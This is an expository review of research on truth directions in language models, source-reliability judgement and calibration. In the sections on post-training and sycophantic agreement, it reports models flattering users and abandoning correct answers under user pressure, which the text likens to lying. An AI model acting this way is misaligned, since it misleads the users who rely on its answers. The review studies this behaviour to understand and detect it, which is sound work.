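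When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds together, it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They take this as proof that general directions exist and that training on one kind at a time had failed to find them. The result does show this for the kinds they tested, but the probe had seen labelled examples of sycophancy and inverted expectations before it was tested on them. A sceptic can reply that, with enough dimensions and labels, one can find a direction for many mixed categories. A harder test would use a kind of lying for which the probe had no training examples, and Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds.

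They also tried to isolate the most general and most specific truth directions. They trained a probe on all areas together, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, were accurate in every area. After deleting the general directions, they trained probes on single areas, and these were accurate in their own area but near chance in others. Separately, they erased whatever separated true from false in one area and retrained probes on the others. The new probes still worked in the areas they were trained on and in some others, but failed in the rest. So this model has multiple truth directions, some much more general than others.

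### A better measure of similarity

Ying and colleagues also explain why earlier comparisons made truth directions look more different than they are. Activations in the 70B model have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation in their data lies along fewer than 100. Two probes can have wildly different weights on the remaining dimensions without this affecting any verdict, because activations barely vary there. Ordinary cosine similarity counts those weights all the same. Their alternative, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, gives each dimension importance according to how much the test data vary along it:

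similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb ÷ (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is a table of how much the test activations vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Suppose there are two uncorrelated dimensions, with variances of 100 and 1. One probe has the weights (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9) ÷ 10 = −0.8, as if they were nearly opposite. The new measure gives (100 − 9) ÷ (100 + 9) = 0.83, which is right because the probes will score most activations similarly.

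Across pairs of datasets, the new measure predicted how well a probe would transfer, with an R² of 0.98, meaning a straight line accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Ordinary cosine similarity had an R² of 0.56 on the same data. Azizian and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.59 between cosine similarity and transfer, equivalent to an R² of 0.35. Ying and colleagues attribute this weak relationship to the use of cosine similarity as the measure.

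The 0.98 is less remarkable than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on fictional statements is almost perfect on fiction, any other probe whose scores closely correlate with its scores will also do well on fiction. The measure therefore nearly restates transfer, and it doesn't explain why two kinds of truth share a direction. It does remove one of the sceptics' arguments, since two directions can be almost perpendicular by the ordinary measure and still pick out the same statements, but probes still fail to transfer in some cases.

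### What post-training changes

Post-training encourages sycophancy, so Ying and colleagues compared post-trained models with their base models. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and applied them to sycophantic lying. In the 70B model, the AUROC fell from 0.74, already a poor score for a lie detector, to 0.62 after post-training. In the 8B Llama model, it fell from 0.74 to 0.59. They suggest that post-training makes the model's internal representation of sycophancy less similar to those of other kinds of untruth, and that this may partly explain why assistants flatter people more than base models do. In two Qwen models, the same shift appeared only when they trained the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights, so the finding depends partly on how one builds the probe.

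Post-training barely changes the truth direction for plain facts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes on a base model and applied them unchanged to its post-trained versions. In tests of Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of statements about common subjects such as cities and inventors, the base model's probes scored within four percentage points of probes trained on the post-trained model itself, and often slightly higher. Adding or subtracting the base model's truth direction in the post-trained model also moved its true-or-false verdicts between 66 and 90 percent of the way to complete confidence in the opposite answer. The direction that makes a model refuse requests transferred less well. Adding the base model's refusal direction to the post-trained model made it refuse only 8 percent of harmless requests, while adding the post-trained model's own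 refusal direction made it refuse all of them.

These findings are compatible, because post-training can change what happens when a user states an opinion without changing how the model distinguishes true from false sentences about cities. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of user opinions on three post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose science questions that a model answered correctly without a user opinion but got wrong when the user added, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". They then patched activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time.

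In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching at the last token began to restore the right answer from about layer 12. The model settles on an answer only from layer 17, so the user's opinion arrives first and affects which answer the model retrieves. A small group of attention heads in the earlier layers carries the opinion, and disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophancy while leaving accuracy on ordinary questions almost unchanged. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

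This affects whether "sycophantic lying" counts as lying. Probes on the early heads could detect the user's answer but not the correct one, and probes on the later heads could detect whichever answer the model was about to give. If the user's opinion diverts the model before it finds the correct answer, there may be no suppressed truth for a truth probe to detect, and we should expect a score near 0.55. Chen and colleagues found a different pattern when the user only asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer. Several heads encoded the original correct answer and seemed to push the model away from it, which is much more like lying. When the user does state an opinion, the correct answer might still survive in parts of the model that the probes did not cover, so whether that case counts as lying is open too.

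### Steering along general and narrow directions

The general directions do worst on Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along different truth directions and measured the change in

log(probability of the correct answer) − log(probability of the wrong answer)

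Most of the narrow directions helped slightly, with an average change of +0.05, or a rise of about 5 percent in the odds of the right answer against the wrong one. The general direction did harm, with an average change of −0.07, or a fall of about 7 percent in those odds. Both effects were larger on questions where the model already strongly favoured the right answer. Steering therefore mainly reinforced existing preferences and seldom corrected a wrong answer.

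Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a blend, and that a part of it related to sycophancy interferes with factual recall. Consistent with this, the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. They also consider the possibility that only narrow directions have any causal role, and that the general one is merely a sum of them that is convenient for a probe. In that case, an observer could read a general truth direction from the model, but the model itself would apply no general standard.

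Du and colleagues found far larger steering effects than Ying and colleagues, using a direction trained on five subjects and tested on a sixth. But Du and colleagues, like Marks and Tegmark, asked the model for a verdict of true or false, while Ying and colleagues measured which answer the model was more likely to give. A signal shared across factual subjects seems to control verdicts when a prompt requests them, but the evidence that it also controls ordinary answers is much weaker.

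### Removing shortcuts from the labels

A probe trained to detect whether a model's answers are correct may learn their length instead if wrong answers tend to be longer. It will then do well on the dataset it was trained on and badly on another. Researchers can avoid this problem with ready-made statements by writing true and false sentences of equal length, but they can't control how a model phrases its own answers.

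A more basic doubt is whether a model's activations represent correctness at all. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe on activations with predictions made from features of the prompt, including how hard that category of question usually is. Across all questions, the activations improved the prediction of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points, and within the category of obscure questions the probe did 2.5 points worse. The paper argues that activations must encode whether a model declines to answer, because the model itself determines this, whereas correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent".

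Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, designed labels that take away the simplest shortcuts. They let a model answer a question, then add either the word "True" or the word "False" after the answer. The probe has to say whether the added word fits:

| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Fits |
| Right | False | Does not fit |
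| Wrong | True | Does not fit |
| Wrong | False | Fits |

The four classes are equally common, and right and wrong answers are each split evenly between the two labels. Knowing that an answer is short therefore doesn't help predict the label, and neither does the added word by itself. A probe can beat chance only by combining the word with something about the answer.

One study trained small neural networks as four-class probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using three post-trained models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters. Without further training, the probes had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, another set of questions, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. Probes trained with ordinary right-or-wrong labels did better on TriviaQA in two of the three models, but the four-class probes scored higher in five of the six tests on new question sets.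 On Gemma-2-2B, for instance, the ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 on TriviaQA to 0.54 on PopQA, while the four-class probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.65. This is what one would expect if ordinary labels had rewarded shortcuts.

The ordinary and four-class probes can't be compared cleanly, because the ordinary probes read the activations at the end of the answer and the four-class probes read them at the added word. Bhandari and colleagues also concede that a flexible probe might still exploit length by combining it with the added word. Suppose 70 percent of short answers are right and 70 percent of long ones are wrong. A probe that outputs "fits" only for a short answer followed by "True" or a long one followed by "False" will be right 70 percent of the time without detecting correctness. A linear probe given only length and the added word could not learn this rule, but a small neural network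 could, and in most of their tests the neural networks beat the linear probes.

Transfer from trivia to other factual questions is also the easy case. Azizian and colleagues had already found that probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions work on other sets, but not on biology or mathematics. Bhandari and colleagues did not test their labels on either of these subjects, the two on which correctness probes failed most clearly.

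## The view that a model should judge sources, and how well models do it

A probe checks a model's internal state for a judgment of whether a claim is true. A model could instead judge a claim by its source's track record. People rely on others' word for most of what they know.

Judging sources doesn't require a definition of truth, and a model could do it even for claims it cannot check. Users also say they want this. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 American users of language models. Most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, and most said they would trust and use a model less if it did not.

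### How much a report should count

The rule for weighing a report follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so 20 percent is odds of 0.25, and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of that number. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability r, whatever the true answer is. It affirms a true claim with probability r and a false one with probability 1 − r, so its "yes" multiplies the odds by r ÷ (1 − r). In log-odds, the report adds a fixed amount:

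log-odds after the report = log-odds before + ln(r ÷ (1 − r))

The table applies the rule to a claim that starts at 20 percent:

| Who affirms the claim | Odds multiplied by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A source that is right 95% of the time | 19 | 83% |
| A source that is right 55% of the time | 1.22 | 23% |
| A source that is right 50% of the time | 1 | 20% |
| A source that is right 5% of the time | 0.05 | 1% |
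| Two independent sources, each right 95% of the time | 361 | 99% |
| A source that is right 95% of the time, and a website that copied it | 19 | 83% |

A source that is nearly always wrong gives a good reason to believe the opposite of what it says. The copied report adds nothing because the website would have copied it whether or not it was true. This is the numerical version of Goldman's point about the guru's followers. The formula changes slightly when there are more than two possible answers. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for multiple-choice questions with four options, where a report adds ln(3r ÷ (1 − r)). A guesser is right a quarter of the time, so a source has no effect when r is 0.25.

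The single number r is a simplification. A newspaper can be reliable on election results but not on nutrition, and a company that is honest about its products may still lie about an accident. The rule also sets a standard for justification, and a justified belief can be false, as it was when geologists rejected continental drift.

### Where the figure for reliability comes from

To use the rule, a model needs a value for r. The obvious way to get one is to count how many of the source's past claims are true. That requires knowing which claims are true, which the rule was supposed to help determine, so the problem of the criterion arises again for sources.

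Comparing sources with one another does not alone show which are reliable. Suppose twenty websites answer the same hundred yes-or-no questions and form two camps of ten that nearly always contradict each other. The first camp might be right 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. But swapping those figures and reversing the assumed correct answer to every question would explain the websites' replies equally well. Burns and colleagues had the same difficulty with their unsupervised probe, which could sort answers into two groups but could not identify which group was true.

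In *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, Hu and Ho (2024) propose a Bayesian model of how people judge testimony, in which a listener estimates a source's expertise and intentions at the same time as the truth of what it says. They conclude that this works only if the listener can start from some knowledge that both sides share. For example, if both know something about whether broccoli is healthy, the listener can use what the source says about broccoli to decide how much to trust what it says about avocados.

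An anchor can help quickly. Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. The source then answers five questions about familiar foods correctly. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the source is an expert by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, so five raise the probability from 50 to 95 percent. The listener can now assign the source an r of about 0.88 when judging its statement about avocados.

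This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, since the listener must already know about broccoli from somewhere. A language model might use arithmetic it can check, code it can run, or simple facts as an anchor, and the probing experiments suggest that it represents the truth of many such facts. The proposal to judge sources therefore depends on the view that models represent truth, at least for easy claims. A bad anchor would also do lasting damage. A model that treated the Earth as flat would rate websites that agree as reliable, and then accept their claims about vaccines.

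The known claims also have to be relevant to the new ones. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models the records of two villagers who forecast the level of a river. One was right in 18 weeks out of 20, the other in 10. Five of the models rated a natural explanation of a local event, such as goat pens causing a summer fever, 18 to 30 points more credible out of 100 when the better forecaster endorsed it. For spiritual explanations, such as spirits from a burial ground, the difference was at most 6 points. Part of the reason is that these models gave spirits almost no credence, but four of the five still showed a gap between natural and spiritual explanations when the prompt described a village where people take spirits to exist. It seems reasonable to give a river forecaster little authority on spirits, but it is less clear why the same record should count for so much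 on fevers.

### Training a model to trust marked sources

Nobody tells a model during pre-training which sources are reliable, but documents carry marks of where they come from, such as a web address or a characteristic style. If text with one mark is consistently more useful for predicting other text, training might lead a model to learn more from text with that mark. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with invented marks.

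They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a set of questions and answers about 4,000 famous people. In most of the questions, they replaced the person's name with a random string. Separate texts defined the strings, and each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the "reliable" tag always matched the questions and answers. For example, a definition might say that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and the answer to what xyz did would be "Queen". Definitions with the "unreliable" tag never matched, so one might say that "abc" was Socrates when the answer to where abc lived was "United Kingdom".

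In a second stage of training, the model saw only definitions of new strings, some with each tag. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new strings more accurately if their definitions had the reliable tag. The second stage did not reward this, since it contained no questions and the model's loss on the two kinds of definition was practically the same. The first stage had therefore made the model learn more from text with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, meaning that the model learned something about how to learn even though the training was not designed to teach it that.

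The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it grew with model size. It disappeared when the tags matched the questions only half the time. When they matched 95 percent of the time, a definition that contradicted the questions but had the reliable tag influenced the model more than one that agreed with them but had the unreliable tag. Trust in a source usually works this way, so a false claim can gain influence from its source's good reputation.

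When asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, which does not fit the other results. It may have mainly learned to discount the bad source. But when the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag, and they do not know why.

They offer two possible mechanisms. The first concerns how each training example changes the model's internal settings. After the first stage, the change from a definition with the reliable tag was more similar to the change from the matching questions, so learning the definition also moved the model towards the right answers. The second is that the model may store definitions in different places according to their tags and mostly retrieve them from the reliable place. However, a linear probe on the activations for a question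 could not identify which tag had introduced the string, at least with the word order used in the main experiment, so the model probably does not look up the tag when it answers. A model might learn more from good sources in this way without being able to identify which of its facts came from them.

In this experiment, a tag was reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training data. If most of that data repeated a conspiracy theory, the same process would favour sources that repeated it too, a danger Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of. They also used only artificial data.

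Later work has mostly given models credibility information more directly. Schuster and colleagues mention that Pan and colleagues trained models in 2024 to use it when generating text. Guan describes a 2026 method called Epistemic Context Learning, in which a model adjusts its trust in other participants based on its history with them.

Training can also create trust that no evidence supports. Guo and colleagues trained a small network on artificial questions with hints from two sources, one informative and one uninformative. At first, the network weighted both correctly. A hint from the informative source raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by 1, and a hint from the uninformative source left them unchanged. The researchers then rewarded the network for giving the suggested answer, whichever source it came from. Afterwards, hints from the uninformative source also moved the network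 substantially towards the suggested answer, though less than hints from the informative one. Post-training that rewards agreement with users could have a similar effect on assistants, but Guo and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the training of the assistants they studied.

### What a masthead changes inside a model

A model that learned to trust some sources more than others might represent their credibility explicitly. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, looked for such a representation in models that read images as well as text. They made screenshots of six news articles on unpolitical topics and changed only the masthead, the newspaper's name at the top of the page. They then asked whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and recorded the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". The table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the probability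 of "Yes" that each corresponds to:

| Masthead | Log-odds of "Yes" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 6.32 | 99.8% |
| Reuters | 5.80 | 99.7% |
| The Guardian | 4.42 | 99% |
| BBC | 3.91 | 98% |
| Daily Mail | 1.48 | 81% |
| Daily Mirror | 1.06 | 74% |
| The Sun | −0.66 | 34% |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | 1% |

The range was about 11 log-odds. With the name hidden and only the logo shown, the range was about 7, in much the same order. Across the seven models tested, the effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

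Liao and Cao used patching to find where in the network the judgement forms. They ran the model on a page from the National Enquirer and, one layer at a time, replaced the last token's activation with its activation from the same page under the Daily Mail's name. The replacement had almost no effect in roughly the first 60 percent of the model's 28 layers. At layer 19 it moved the judgement 37 percent of the way to the Daily Mail's, and by layer 21 it changed the answer from "No" to "Yes". In InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, the change occurred at about the same relative depth.

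A simple probe could separate the respectable outlets from the others perfectly at every layer, including the first, because it only had to recognise eight names. That result alone would have been misleading, since patching showed that this information had no influence on the verdict until much later layers.

Steering gave further evidence that the model uses what it represents. Shifting the activations for the four respectable outlets along a credibility direction at layer 20 reduced their lead over the others by 41 percent. The same direction also worked, at 61 percent of its original strength, on seven outlets that had not been used to find it, including NPR and InfoWars. So this model has a general representation of something like credibility, which helps determine its answers about a source.

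It is harder to say whether the representation tracks reliability. The model's ranking correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets, but the comparison covered only eight outlets, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The model also made at least one clear error by this standard, scoring the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror although Media Bias/Fact Check rates the Mail low and the Mirror higher. The four outlets at the top are also the most prestigious, so the model may be representing prestige, which is closer to acceptance by competent people than to a record of being right.

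Liao and Cao draw a stronger conclusion, that the model defers to the source over the evidence in the article. They wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one citing named people and public records and the other full of anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet's name affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing, and even the sensational version kept a positive score under a respectable name. But the question was whether the page came from a credible news source, and the outlet's name should outweigh a single article in answering that. An experiment on deference would have to ask whether the article's claims are true.

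### Reliability and popularity

Ashkinaze and colleagues came closer to this test by measuring how far a source changes a model's own answer. They asked 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in Haiti in 1984. They then told the model that a particular news website gave a figure, and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 websites ranged from obscure to popular and from unreliable to reliable, according to a score that combines several published ratings.

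A model with good "source discernment" should change its answer more when the website is more reliable. The correlation between the size of the change and the website's reliability was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model, where 0 is no relationship. These correlations mix questions whose answers differ enormously in size, which could hide some sensitivity. But in pairs of trials with the same question and multiplier, the more reliable website produced the larger change only 51 or 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures, but no better at distinguishing sources.

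The size of the change had a correlation of 0.07 with popularity and 0.03 with reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a substitute for trustworthiness. This is plausible, since popular websites appear much more often in the training text, but both correlations are so small that neither property can explain much of what the models did.

The models might have misjudged the websites, or judged them well but not used those judgements in their answers. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers had the models rate each website's reliability before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so they were partly accurate but included many mistakes. With this prompt, the size of the change in a model's answer had a correlation of 0.46 with the model's own rating and only 0.09 with the published score. Asking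 for ratings therefore led the models to use them to some extent, but the ratings were not accurate enough to help much.

The design makes it partly reasonable to ignore the source. The researchers chose the multiplier without regard to the website, so about four figures in five were wrong on the best and worst websites alike, and giving more weight to reliable websites would not have made a model more accurate. A model received one figure at a time, so it could not detect this, but it could often have detected that a figure was absurd. Suppose a model's own knowledge gives a figure one chance in a thousand of being right. By Bayes' rule, a source that is right 95 percent of the time raises this to about 2 percent, and one that is right 55 percent of the time raises it to about 0.1 percent. In both cases the model should keep its own answer. GPT-5 fits this pattern. It kept 92 percent of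 its correct answers and was the best model at favouring figures closer to the truth, but its correlation with source reliability was only 0.03.

The models' behavior could be reasonable for other reasons. The user may have misquoted the website, although two of the models behaved similarly when the prompt presented the figure as a verified search result. A website's general reliability is also weak evidence of whether it copied a World Bank statistic correctly.

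These points only partly justify the models' behavior. Their first answer was wrong in 64 percent of trials, and the source of a suggested answer matters more when a model's own answer is likely to be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that these models made little use of what they had learned about real websites, but weaker evidence that this made them less accurate, because the design gave them no way to improve their accuracy by judging sources better.

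### Recognising the better record and acting on it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, avoided relying on what a model knows about real websites by putting each source's record in the prompt. In their scenarios, two observers contradict each other about a state of affairs. One observer had been correct in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model which observer had the better record and which state the evidence supported. They then swapped the records, left everything else the same, and measured how much the model's choices changed.

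The table gives the results for seven of the thirteen models, in percentages and percentage points:

| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100 | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 |

All seven models could tell which observer had the better record, but they differed in how much this affected their choices. GPT-6 Sol always sided with that observer, while the records had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices.

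Zhang and colleagues do not mark these choices as right or wrong, because the scenario does not specify what happened. Bayes' rule still favours one of them. If the two states are equally likely beforehand, a report from the observer with seven successes in eight multiplies the odds by 7, and the other observer's contrary report does not change them, so the first observer is right with a probability of 88 percent. Eight reports are a small sample, and a common correction adds one success and one failure to each record, which lowers the figure to 80 percent. A model that always chose the more probable state would switch its choice every time the records were swapped and score 100. A model that chose each state with a frequency equal to its probability would score between 60 and 75. A score near zero means that evidence the model has correctly identified has little effect on its choices.

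The models with low scores were often responding to other features of the scenario. GPT-5.4 hardly reacted to the records, but its choices moved by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from independent observations, which is a legitimate consideration. Qwen3.5-27B's choices moved by 44 points when the researchers changed only the order in which the text presented the events, which should not have mattered.

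A source's record can influence a model more if the prompt draws attention to it. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts just before the question, the effect on Qwen3.5-27B of swapping the sources' records rose from 1 to 26 points. Arranging the same facts by source made no further difference. When they added a general principle for weighing evidence, the effect reached 64 points on that model and 65 on Qwen3.6-27B. On the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it stayed below 1 point with every prompt. The two larger models could evidently follow a standard for judging sources when the prompt stated one, but they applied very little of it on their own.

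Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap in *The SMeL Test*. Models that could identify untrustworthy sources still repeated facts from fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy texts, even when told to ignore such sources. When the only relevant document was untrustworthy, every model repeated its contents more than 35 percent of the time, and most did so nearly always. The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the bad one, and those that reasoned step by step before answering did best. These models are now old, and GPT-6 Sol's success with the observers suggests that at least some newer ones have improved.

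Guo and colleagues compared models' responses to a source's stated accuracy with the exact Bayesian value. They told two very small models, with about 2 billion parameters each, that a predictor of stated accuracy had suggested a certain answer to a multiple-choice question. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should increase the shift towards that answer by 5.89 log-odds. The actual increase was 1.46 in Qwen 3.5-2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as zero, and they moved slightly towards suggestions from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". They moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, but they did not treat a source's unreliability as a reason against its claim.

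Using a source properly also means no longer relying on its report when better evidence arrives. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a report about how often a coin lands heads, from a source described as accurate either 95 or 55 percent of the time. They then showed the models actual tosses. Only Qwen3-32B both gave the report less weight when the source was less reliable and dropped it once the tosses contradicted it.

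### Counting one origin once

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality. They took the fictional people, buildings and events in the tables from an existing dataset and attributed the tables to invented sources, so the models had no real names to recognise. The models still showed consistent preferences, and eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also found that repeating a report can matter more than who made it, although by Bayes' rule repetition should have no effect.

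The researchers then showed the models a social media user's table twice and a government agency's competing table once. All the models now preferred the social media user's version. Repetition shifted their preference by 30 points on average, almost as much as the 34-point shift from showing identical tables from two different users. When the researchers instead put both users' names above a single table, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of users named as its source.

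Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite with Qwen3.5-27B. Repeating a report changed the model's choices by 2 points, and having another person pass on the same observation changed them by 6. A report based on a separate observation changed them by 59, so the model came close to counting each origin once. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios state which observation each message comes from, whereas Schuster and colleagues showed only tables with names on them. Schuster and colleagues also tested older models and read the probability of each answer directly, so the models could not reason before answering.

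Training can reduce the effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as it had given without the repetition. This training, combined with a prompt to consider the sources' credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79 percent and kept most of the model's original preferences, even for types of source absent from the training. But the repeated tables were exact copies. Websites that take a claim from one another usually reword it and often leave out where they found it, so a model would first have to detect that the reports share an origin.

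## The view that calibrated confidence is enough

On the least demanding view of valid information, a language model needs only to attach a well-calibrated probability to everything it asserts, so that the claims it rates at 80 percent turn out to be right 80 percent of the time. It doesn't need anything like a concept of truth. A person who knows that a claim has an 80 percent chance of being right can decide whether that is good enough for their purpose. It may be enough for choosing a restaurant but far too low for choosing a dose of medicine.

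The view is attractive in practice because nobody has to find a truth direction or estimate the reliability of every website, and anyone can test the model from outside by comparing its stated probabilities with how often it is right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious case for it in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, arguing that invented facts, needless refusals and pointless web searches are all forms of miscalibration, and that a reliable probability would let a system decide when to answer, when to look something up and when to ask a person. They don't promise an end to errors, since a calibrated model will still get 30 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence wrong.

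### Measuring calibration

The statistician A. P. Dawid explained calibration in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. Among the days on which the forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it should rain on about 30 percent. For a model that answers questions, the condition is

P(the answer is right, given a stated confidence of t) = t, for every t

Few answers in a real test have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, often ten of them, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

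ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 48 (80 percent) right. It gives another 40 answers with 60 percent confidence and gets 24 (60 percent) right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The formula ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so researchers often also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

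The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its real probability. If a claim has a probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected penalty is

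p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the last term, and the first is zero only if q equals p. With p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.5, and 0.30 for a report of 1. Many natural-looking rules don't give the honest report the lowest average penalty. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between the report and the outcome, it would average 0.42 for the honest report and only 0.30 for a report of 1, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

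The pre-training loss is also a proper scoring rule, which helps explain why base models tend to be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues make this connection exact by showing that δ, the miscalibration term in their inequality, is the rate at which the loss would change if one scaled all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. If δ is not zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, and training will usually find it.

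### Calibrated and useless

On a set of claims of which half are true, a model that always answers "50 percent" is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone. The table compares it with two models that each favour the correct side 90 percent of the time:

| Probabilities the model gives | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every claim | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

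For the second model, the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 on nine claims in ten and 0.9² = 0.81 on the tenth, for an average of 0.09. The third model is overconfident and has the worst ECE of the three, but it is far more useful than the first.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration penalty − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall share of true claims. That share is 50 percent here, so the uncertainty is 0.25. Resolution measures how much the share of true claims differs between the groups the model sorts claims into. In the second and third rows, the groups are 90 and 10 percent true, each 40 points from the overall share, so the resolution is 0.4² = 0.16. The calibration penalty is 0 in the second row and 0.09² = 0.0081 in the third.

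A defender of the view must therefore require resolution as well as calibration, which partly concedes the point to those who think models represent truth. A model can't give high probabilities to mostly true claims and low ones to mostly false claims unless something inside it differs between the two. But the difference may be crude, since a model could get some resolution just by lowering its confidence on obscure subjects, without assessing the particular claim.

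Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model is 80 percent confident on both medical and geographical questions, but gets 60 percent of the medical ones right and all of the geographical ones. With equal numbers of each, its ECE is zero, even though it is overconfident on medical questions. Calibration justifies reliance only if it holds for the kind of question the user is asking.

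### Why calibrated models make things up

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) gave the view early support. One of the paper's methods was to show a model a proposed answer, ask whether it was correct, and take the probability of the word "true" as the model's confidence. Kalai and Vempala cite the paper in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) among the evidence that models can often recognise their own inventions. They explain that models still produce these inventions because pre-training rewards good prediction, and for some facts a good predictor has to make things up.

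Their example is a post about what a named person ate for lunch, where and on which day. The argument runs as follows:

1. No rule determines who ate what, so a model can learn such facts only by reading them.
2. If half of the lunch reports in the training text appear exactly once, then about half of the next batch of reports will be new. This is an old statistical estimate due to Alan Turing.
3. A calibrated model must therefore give about half of its probability to lunches it has never read about.
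4. Far more plausible lunches are false than true, and the model can't tell which are which. Nearly everything it generates from this half will be false.

The resulting bound is

rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as false possibilities outnumber true ones. The bound doesn't cover arithmetic, which follows rules. It also doesn't cover the titles of published articles, which usually appear many times in the training text, so invented references must have another cause.

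The theorem is a weaker objection to the view than it sounds, because "calibrated" here describes the probabilities with which a model generates text, not the confidence it states. A model can generate a birthday and add that the date is almost certainly wrong, or it can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never make anything up if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. It would predict text poorly, but users don't need an assistant to do that.

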